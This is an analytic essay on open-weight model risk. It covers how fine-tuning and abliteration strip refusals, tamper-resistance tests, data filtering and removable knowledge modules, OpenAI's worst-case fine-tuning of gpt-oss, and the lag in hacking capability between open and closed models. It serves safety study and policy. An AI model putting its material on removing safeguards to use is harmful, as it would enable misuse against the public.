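Models can be compressed below the common 4 bits per weight, which further reduces the hardware needed to run them. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-GGUF* offers copies of Z.ai's model for home use, including one whose label indicates fewer than 2 bits per weight. At 2 bits, K3 would shrink to 700 gigabytes. Compression this heavy usually makes a model less accurate, so a user would have to test whether it kept enough of the ability they wanted.

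Authorities could look for private machines that run large models, but these would be hard to spot. Two servers with eight H200s each draw roughly 20 kilowatts at full load, about as much as two or three electric cars charging at home. Finding one would also be little evidence of misuse. After Hugging Face had trouble getting help from commercial models in July 2026, Boudier (2026) urged corporate security teams in *Be Ready Before the Attack* to set up an open model on their own hardware in advance. If many companies take this advice, thousands of private servers will be running capable models for legitimate purposes.

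Developers can still find some indirect signs of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of similar hosted models, testing altered versions posted publicly, and sharing incident reports. If criminals are using hosted models for a new kind of fraud, others are probably trying the same thing with downloaded ones. A bank could use that warning to change its checks, even without knowing which computers the fraud was coming from.

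## Whether safeguards can survive in a downloaded model

When someone runs a model on a private machine, no host can refuse a request, so any protection has to be in the weights. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which hides a capability the model still has, or try to build a model that lacks the capability. Hidden capabilities have proved easy for anyone with the weights to recover, while missing ones are much harder to add, although a determined user can sometimes work around the gap.

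### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. If the text includes virology papers, the model learns some virology. The developer then trains it much more briefly on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests. This second stage, called fine-tuning, changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" on top of the underlying capabilities.

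Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to answer instead of refusing. This usually takes only a little training, because the refusals took only a little to add. Abliteration, which suppresses refusals without retraining, takes even less computing power. Some developers also publish a separate filter that checks requests and answers, but a user can leave it switched off.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may weaken them without noticing.

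Developers have tried to erase dangerous knowledge from models after pretraining, a technique called unlearning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers had reversed it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. A model that recovers knowledge from so few examples had probably never lost it.

### Training meant to resist alteration

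Some researchers try to make safeguards last by simulating harmful fine-tuning while they train a model and adjusting the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. Another approach, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes harmful material.

The inventors of such defences often report that a model withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attacked the same kinds of defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. A defence can work against the attack its inventors had in mind and fail when someone changes the fine-tuning settings.

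In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test. They subjected 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, to nine kinds of tampering, from innocent fine-tuning to deliberate training on harmful answers. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. A scoring program then rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

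The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition the results would be misleading, because crude tampering can badly damage a model's abilities. An attack optimized only for the highest harm score cut a Qwen model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with every request but be of little use to a criminal.

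Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 45% to about 18%, even before any attack. Few developers would publish a model that had lost that much capability.

Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defences on three models, and none held against the full set of attacks. Some did better against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. After careful tuning, one defence cut a model's harm score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the score still reached at least 0.82 with each of the two defences tuned this way. Defences like these might protect a company that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few bad examples, but they would not stop someone trying to remove the safeguards.

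Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter.

### Altered models in circulation

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to alter one, because others have already posted thousands. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had mostly made the copies so that the models would run on ordinary computers.

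Production of altered models sped up in November 2025, when a free tool reduced the work to a single command. People had posted about 89 original altered models a month over the previous 22 months, and they posted about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of accounts producing them also grew, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

These figures are approximate because 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the search results and did not have people check its decisions. An academic paper, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified 11,598 "uncensored" models by tracing how models and training datasets on Hugging Face were related. The team tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

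However, their definition also included models that had never had safeguards. The most popular model on their list, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral had published without any moderation. Many people download such a model to build their own products, so its download count is weak evidence of demand for models that have had their safeguards removed.

There is less evidence about how people use uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended them. General chatbots made up 37% and cybersecurity tools 16%. The company classified 411 of the applications, or a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes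 for commercial criminal chatbots. These counts don't show how many crimes the models helped with, and they leave out applications that people keep private.

An altered model may also be less dangerous than its label suggests. An earlier survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that uncensored models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so the safeguards are often not fully removed. About 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' collection had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. A model of that size may answer every question about a pathogen but get the important ones wrong.

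Copying is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, whereas most producers had posted only one model. A repository could probably reduce casual access more by dealing with a few busy copiers than by pursuing a thousand producers, at least until others took over the copying.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a model never reads about a subject, removing its refusals should reveal little about it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with material relevant to biological threats filtered out. Their filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. Documents with at least two could then go to a small AI classifier, which judged whether they were really about a dangerous subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the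 computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

To avoid working with truly dangerous information, the researchers tested for related but less harmful knowledge, using a public set of multiple-choice questions. Many were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version that did not show the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their performance outside biology did not suffer noticeably.

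The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier defences had lasted. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

That is a strong result compared with earlier defences, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two H200 accelerators, or roughly $100 at $3 an hour each, and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Anyone who can run such an attack can afford to run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues accept this and suggest that the main obstacle may be getting good training data. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 producing the dataset and questions used in the study, and producing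 truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

This obstacle would protect against novices better than against a well-funded group, which could publish the restored weights for everyone else.

Filtering also failed when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking kept them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

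The team points out that a user who already has the right paper may not gain much from a model that can repeat its contents. But a novice may need help finding the right papers and combining them, and a model trained on filtered data might be worse at this, just as people without training search less well than experts. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. If filtered models do search badly, filtering would still be useful against people who have internet access.

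The team also tried teaching its models false information about biological threats by mixing in documents that another AI model had rewritten to be wrong. This added no clear protection, and some models improved on the test, perhaps because the false documents still familiarised them with biological vocabulary.

Filtering training data works better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text without making models reliably harder to turn toxic, presumably because a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. Hacking knowledge is hard to filter because programmers need many of the same skills, so removing everything useful to an attacker could ruin a model as a programming assistant. Filtering is therefore most promising for biological weapons, where partial controls on access help least.

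Nobody has shown that filtering works in a leading model. The filtered models were small, had not been trained as chatbots and lagged behind other models of their size. O'Brien's team also attacked its own defence, and Hossain's group did not test defences that rely on a model's ignorance, so a stronger attack by outsiders might restore the missing knowledge sooner.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

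Filtering forces a developer to leave a subject out of the model for everyone, including customers it trusts, or to pay for a second training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose storing sensitive knowledge in parts of the model that the developer can remove. Most of the researchers work at the software company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic, which also supplied computing power.

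The GRAM method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module learns from all of them, but the shared part of the model learns from only some (half in the main experiment). Letting the shared part learn from more of the papers would make the model better at virology, but more of the knowledge would remain after someone removed the module.

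The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. One training run produced a model from which the developer could remove any combination of the four, giving 16 possible versions. Producing just five of these versions as separate filtered models would have taken five times as much training.

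Roland and colleagues measured what was left by comparing the model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

*compute ratio* = *C*(tested model's error) / *C*(ordinary model's final error)

Here *C* is the amount of training the ordinary model needed to reduce its error in predicting text on the subject to a given level. A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts the text as well as the fully trained ordinary one. A ratio of 0.5 means it predicts it only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

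In an early trial on children's stories, the ratio averaged 0.95 for topics the researchers kept. For one topic they removed, it was 0.61, close to the 0.65 for a model that had never been trained on stories about that topic. Both figures are well above zero because general knowledge of language helps with any subject. A low ratio therefore shows that the model lacks specialised learning on a subject, but the model may still be useful there.

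On the four realistic subjects, GRAM closely matched filtering. It did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels, and much of a real dataset might lack them. In that case, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. With filtering, unlabelled virology papers still train the whole model, whereas in GRAM a module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb much of their content.

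A developer could use this technique to publish weights without the virology module while keeping the complete model on its own servers for vetted laboratories. It would have to delete the module from the published file, because users could switch a disabled one back on. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei described the research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. But if a developer only wants to publish one harmless model, ordinary filtering would achieve much the same result.

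The evidence on tampering is also weaker than it is for filtering. Roland and colleagues tried to restore removed subjects with about half a million tokens, while O'Brien's team used about 600 times as many. They say this represents a limited adversary and expect a larger effort to recover part of the knowledge. The removed subjects became harder to recover as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but Kimi K3 is 560 times larger than the largest of them. The researchers also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

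### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that cannot guarantee its safeguards can still find out what an attacker would gain by removing them, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) set out two questions. One was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to a "High" level of danger, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The other was whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

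Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tested gpt-oss by modifying it as an attacker might. They assumed a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly 0% while its general abilities stayed intact. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

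They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below High, and three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Test of the fine-tuned model | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
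| Written answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add a little to the biological capabilities already available.

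That second conclusion is about marginal risk:

*marginal risk* = *expected harm if the model is published* − *expected harm if it is not*

The test used the difference in scores between gpt-oss and existing models as an indirect estimate of the difference in harm. The latter depends on what attackers would otherwise use, and Zhang notes that evaluators often struggle to establish such a baseline.

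Some of OpenAI's choices raised the estimate and others lowered it. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it probably exaggerated the gap between them and gpt-oss. Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60 and a rival without fine-tuning scores 55. If the same fine-tuning would raise the rival to 58, the real gap is 2 points instead of 5.

The comparison with o3 could make the release look safer than it was. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what people might get by tricking the hosted model. But o3's users had to get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, while users of gpt-oss could work in private. An open model can therefore add risk even if it is no more capable than a closed one. Wallace's team warned, as Tse and colleagues did, that small increases in risk can add up.

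The test also gave a less encouraging result about filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. This is compatible with O'Brien's results, since halving a dataset leaves a lot to learn from, and the two OpenAI models may have differed in other respects. But it suggests that a developer should test whether a filtered model lacks the hazardous knowledge before relying on the filtering.

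Few developers have published anything comparable. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Thinking Machines' test of Inkling is another example. Without such tests, a low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence of what a model can do once somebody alters it.

The hacking results are the clearest example of a missing capability. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so the extra training had no hidden ability to release, and the model's score on professional challenges barely changed. Without hints, neither the altered model nor o3 completed any of the simulated attacks on computer networks. gpt-oss mismanaged its time, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. These are general weaknesses that developers were already working to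 fix for ordinary customers. A missing capability therefore offers protection only until someone publishes a better model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 about a year later.

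## How soon another developer releases the same capability

Withholding a model keeps its abilities from the public only until someone publishes another model that has them. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag were only a few weeks, withholding a model would achieve almost nothing, as the rainwater objection claims. Recent measurements of the lag range from three to ten months, depending on the skill and the tests.

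### Measuring the lag

Analysts usually start with an open-weight model and look for the first closed model that scored at least as well. If the open model came out on date *D* and the closed one on date *T*, then

*capability lag* = *D* − *T*

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to a general index of AI ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the index against GLM-5.2's 51. The formula gives the age of the closed model that an open one has caught up with, not the time it will take to catch up with today's best.

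*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag in October 2025 at about three months. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI took about eight months to gain a similar number of points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so points do not convert into months at a fixed rate. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 put the lag at under a year.

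The most detailed measurements are for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute used two kinds of test. Given five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. For most of 2025 the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

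Epoch AI also has a hacking index, built from about fifteen benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models with 160 points, between GPT-5.4 (March, 157 points) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162 points). They put the lag at six to seven months, counting back from October. It would be closer to five months if counted from late August, when Z.ai published the weights.

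The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a much longer lag on those with private questions.

| Measurement | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | General | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
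| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | Various | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | Various | 8 to 10 months |

The two hacking measurements use different tests and count from different dates, so they don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

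### Why scores can understate the gap

A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark, or train on its questions by accident. If developers of open models do this more than developers of closed models, public benchmarks make the lag look too short. This may explain why the lag measured with private questions was longer.

Benchmarks can also be too easy to show which model is better, because several models answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found this problem in comparisons of Anthropic's Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the tests were close to the maximum, and some of the results came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview. On newer and harder tests, the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, which are working attacks on known flaws.

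An average score can understate how far one model trails another at the step that matters most. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The test gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI (2026), and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The last stage, which matters most to someone who wants to take over a computer, is running any code they like on it. The American models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 never did.

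Small differences in reliability between models matter more on long tasks. If an attack has 32 steps and every one has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete it in 52% of attempts, but a model that gets each step right 94% of the time will complete it in only 14%. The two models would score nearly the same on a test of single steps.

Other features of the tests make open models look further behind than they are in practice. The American and British testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, though a determined attacker might. Open models are also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so the same budget buys about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek.

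All of this detail concerns hacking, and AISI cautioned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. A five-month lag in hacking can't be used to predict the lag in designing a pathogen.

### When open models caught up with Mythos

Mythos Preview is a good test of the objection because Anthropic withheld it to give defenders time. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. Before the end of the month, the British institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

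However, GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so its release did not make the capability available to everyone. A second closed developer weakens a restriction by adding another company whose controls might fail, while an open-weight release removes such controls altogether.

Supporters of the objection also pointed to Vidoc and Aisle, the firms that got comparable results from older models within weeks. Aisle used small open-weight models, while Vidoc used closed ones that were already on public sale. Epoch AI's review partly reconciles those results with the later tests by separating finding flaws from exploiting them. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, so much of that ability was public before Anthropic withheld anything. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had used other AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw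 and raised four false alarms. Mythos Preview's clear advance was in turning flaws into attacks, an ability that was not yet public.

Open-weight models approached Mythos Preview over the following months:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Reached step 11 of the 32-step attack on average |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished in 1 of 10 attempts |
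| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, against 165 for Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Finished a new simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for Mythos 5 |

The last result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview in June, and Anthropic rated it modestly better at hacking. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has therefore probably caught up with Mythos Preview too, about seven months after Anthropic announced that model.

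The evidence supports no claim stronger than "probably." The institute did not run the two models side by side, and three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the simulated networks had no human defenders. The tests also measured whole attacks on networks, so they do not show whether K3.1 Pro can write exploits for Chrome as well as Mythos Preview could. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

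Forecasts made in the spring and summer were roughly right, though some were too cautious. Schneier assumed in June that open models were less than a year behind the frontier. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported a British warning that open models could soon have skills like those of Mythos. Trend lines suggested a longer wait. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, with a range of 3 to 13 months. If open models followed the same trend four to seven months behind, they would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April, between March and June 2027. Moonshot seems to have matched it on the simulated networks well before then.

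Closed models improved in the meantime. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed the institute's hardest network, which K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed to complete. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the current closed frontier in 2027.

Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gained more than "almost nothing", because it kept the full capability out of public hands for around seven months. That is long enough to repair a lot of software if people use the time.

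### What closes the gap

Developers of open models catch up partly because others publish their methods. Two students could reproduce GPT-2 because OpenAI had described its design, and large companies now learn from each other in the same way. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it explained how it had trained the model to reason by rewarding correct answers. Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, built its main model of 2025, Kimi K2, on a design close to the one DeepSeek had published for V3.

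Closed developers publish much less about their methods, although, as Brundage noted, it helps a rival just to know that something is possible.

Distillation helps a rival more directly, though how much it helps is hard to judge. Anthropic said three Chinese laboratories had collected 16 million exchanges from Claude, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are at least as well known as MiniMax's, so the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gained.

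Distillation cannot replace the main part of training. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, nearly 500 times as many. The copied answers are more useful in the short later stage, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write programs and use tools. A modest number of good examples can make a large difference at that stage, but a laboratory still needs the chips and staff to build a strong model first.

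Distillation may also pass on some skills better than others. The Decoder suggested that this could explain why K3 did so much worse at exploits than at other work. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. If a hosted model refuses to write exploits, its answers contain few exploits to learn from, so a model trained on them would learn ordinary programming but not exploit writing. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. If it is right, a host's safeguards slow the spread of the skill to open models as well as limiting misuse by the host's own customers.

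### The falling cost of running a model

Once an open-weight model has a capability, that capability quickly gets cheaper to use. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, from 2023 onwards. At that rate, a workload that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two.

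The rate at which prices fall varies a good deal. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report, for example, that scoring 75% on a hard science exam cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later, a 750-fold fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower average fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would reduce the cost of the $10,000 workload to between $100 and $400 after two years. None of these figures measures the cost of hacking or biology tasks.

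They also measure the cost of running models, not of training them, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) made clear. Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper too, but apparently more slowly. Mosaic's offer to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price two years later implies that the cost fell about 3-fold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $500 million to train would still cost about $160 million a year later and $50 million after two years. A 13-fold fall in running costs therefore doesn't show how many more companies can afford to build a frontier model.

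Lower running costs mostly affect who can use a model after its release. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. A publicly released capability is therefore available first to people who can pay for a data centre and later to people with a gaming computer. Controls on hosts can still have some effect during that interval.

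Attacks also get cheaper. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the fix appears in the public source code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study it to identify the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the cost fell as fast as it did on Roodman's benchmarks, the same attack would cost about $77 a year later.

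### The few companies that publish strong models

Training is still expensive enough to keep the number of suppliers small. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Open-weight developers spend much less because they can use methods that others have found, but they still need thousands of chips, and they give away models that were expensive to make.

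The five open-weight models in the hacking comparisons (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro) came from just three companies, all Chinese. OpenAI, Mistral and Thinking Machines also publish weights, and Meta plans to do so again, but none of them made the leading open model in these tests.

When a capability has few suppliers, each one's decision about releasing it is important. Suppose *n* developers are working towards it independently, and each has the same chance of publishing in any given month. If each would take *m* months on average, the first will publish after about *m*/*n* months.

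| Developers | Average time for each | Expected wait for the first | Expected wait if one drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 20 | 120 months | 6 months | 6.3 months |

The public waits six months in both of these invented cases. Persuading one of twenty developers to stop hardly lengthens that wait, so the comparison with rain is a good one there. If there are only three developers, persuading one to stop lengthens the wait by half. The real companies are not independent. They share methods, buy similar chips and answer to the same government, which makes a pause by all three at once much more likely than the calculation assumes.

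Chinese companies' reasons for publishing could also change. Open weights help them win foreign customers who won't send data to servers in China, and let other firms supply the chips to serve those customers. But a company earns little from people who run its model themselves. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max, on its own servers, and Z.ai has had shareholders to satisfy since it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October but didn't publish the weights until November. If a company can delay publication by a month for commercial reasons, it could also delay by six months or stop publishing its best models.

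### What Beijing might do

The Chinese government could make that decision for all of them, and it had reportedly discussed export limits with some of them by early July 2026. It would not need a new kind of law, because it already keeps a list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. In August 2020 it added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, which gave it a say in any sale of the app. It could add the weights of frontier models in the same way.

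They had not stopped the strongest releases by the end of the year. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, both after the reported talks.

The Chinese government has reasons both to allow and to restrict open-weight releases. Open models have spread Chinese technology around the world at a time when American companies charge more and sometimes cut off foreign users. But a model that can break into a company network for $42 is as useful against Chinese hospitals as American ones, and foreign rivals can study any weights that China gives away. A restriction meant to protect China's technology would also slow the public spread of dangerous capabilities, even if nobody intended that.

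Such a restriction would also affect developers elsewhere. OpenAI and Thinking Machines justified their releases partly by showing that they added little to the open models already available. If Chinese companies stopped publishing open models, that baseline would stop rising, and a developer making the same comparison would have a harder time justifying the release of a stronger model. Developers who do not make such comparisons could still release one.

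### Limits on chips and distillation

The United States cannot order Moonshot to withhold a model, but it can slow the development of the next one. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese laboratories have made up part of the difference by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown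 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot's models are five months behind when they come out, and closed models improve steadily. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its newest model is eight months behind on average and 11 months behind just before its replacement arrives. If it releases one every 12 months, those lags grow to 11 and 17 months. In this example, the rule would add about three months to the average lag. It would add less if Z.ai or DeepSeek published a strong model in between, but they may face the same shortage.

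This estimate depends on the rule working. A company that expects to lose access has an interest in saying that the loss would be severe, since it may hope for a licence or a change of policy. Smuggling could also undermine the rule. The Decoder reported that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of, among other things, using Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow it to have. Z.ai still produced the two GLM models that led the open-weight field in June and August 2026 after the Commerce Department put it on its Entity List in January 2025, although it might have produced stronger models, or produced them sooner, without the listing.

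Distillation partly makes up for a shortage of chips, so chip controls work better when hosts also make copying harder. Hosts can close suspicious accounts and make each answer less useful to a copier. Since 2024, for example, OpenAI has shown users only a summary of the intermediate steps its reasoning models write, so that rivals cannot train on the steps themselves. This also makes it harder for honest customers to check how a model reached its answer.

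Account-level controls cannot stop distillation completely. Customers post a model's answers online, build them into products and collect them in public datasets, and a laboratory can gather this material without opening an account. Stricter controls would probably raise the cost of distillation and lengthen the lag. Nobody can yet say how many months they would add, because the published evidence gives the number of accounts and exchanges but not the time a laboratory saves by distilling.

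Chip controls may encourage some companies to release their models' weights. A laboratory that cannot get enough chips to serve its own customers can release the weights and let hosts in other countries run the model for them. The controls could therefore reduce the number of new Chinese models without reducing the share that are open.

### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the companies that can now train a frontier model. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement was short and easy for both sides to accept because neither wanted to give up that control.

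A similar agreement on weights might cover only models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Neither country would have to reveal its military work or stop using its best models at home, and each would keep the authority to test its own companies' models.

An agreement not to publish would also be unusually easy to monitor. Arms inspectors have to search for hidden missiles, but companies publish weights openly, so the other government would know within hours. By then, people would already have copied the weights. Monitoring could discourage a government from deliberately breaking the agreement, but it could not undo a mistaken release, so each side would have to trust the other's pre-release tests.

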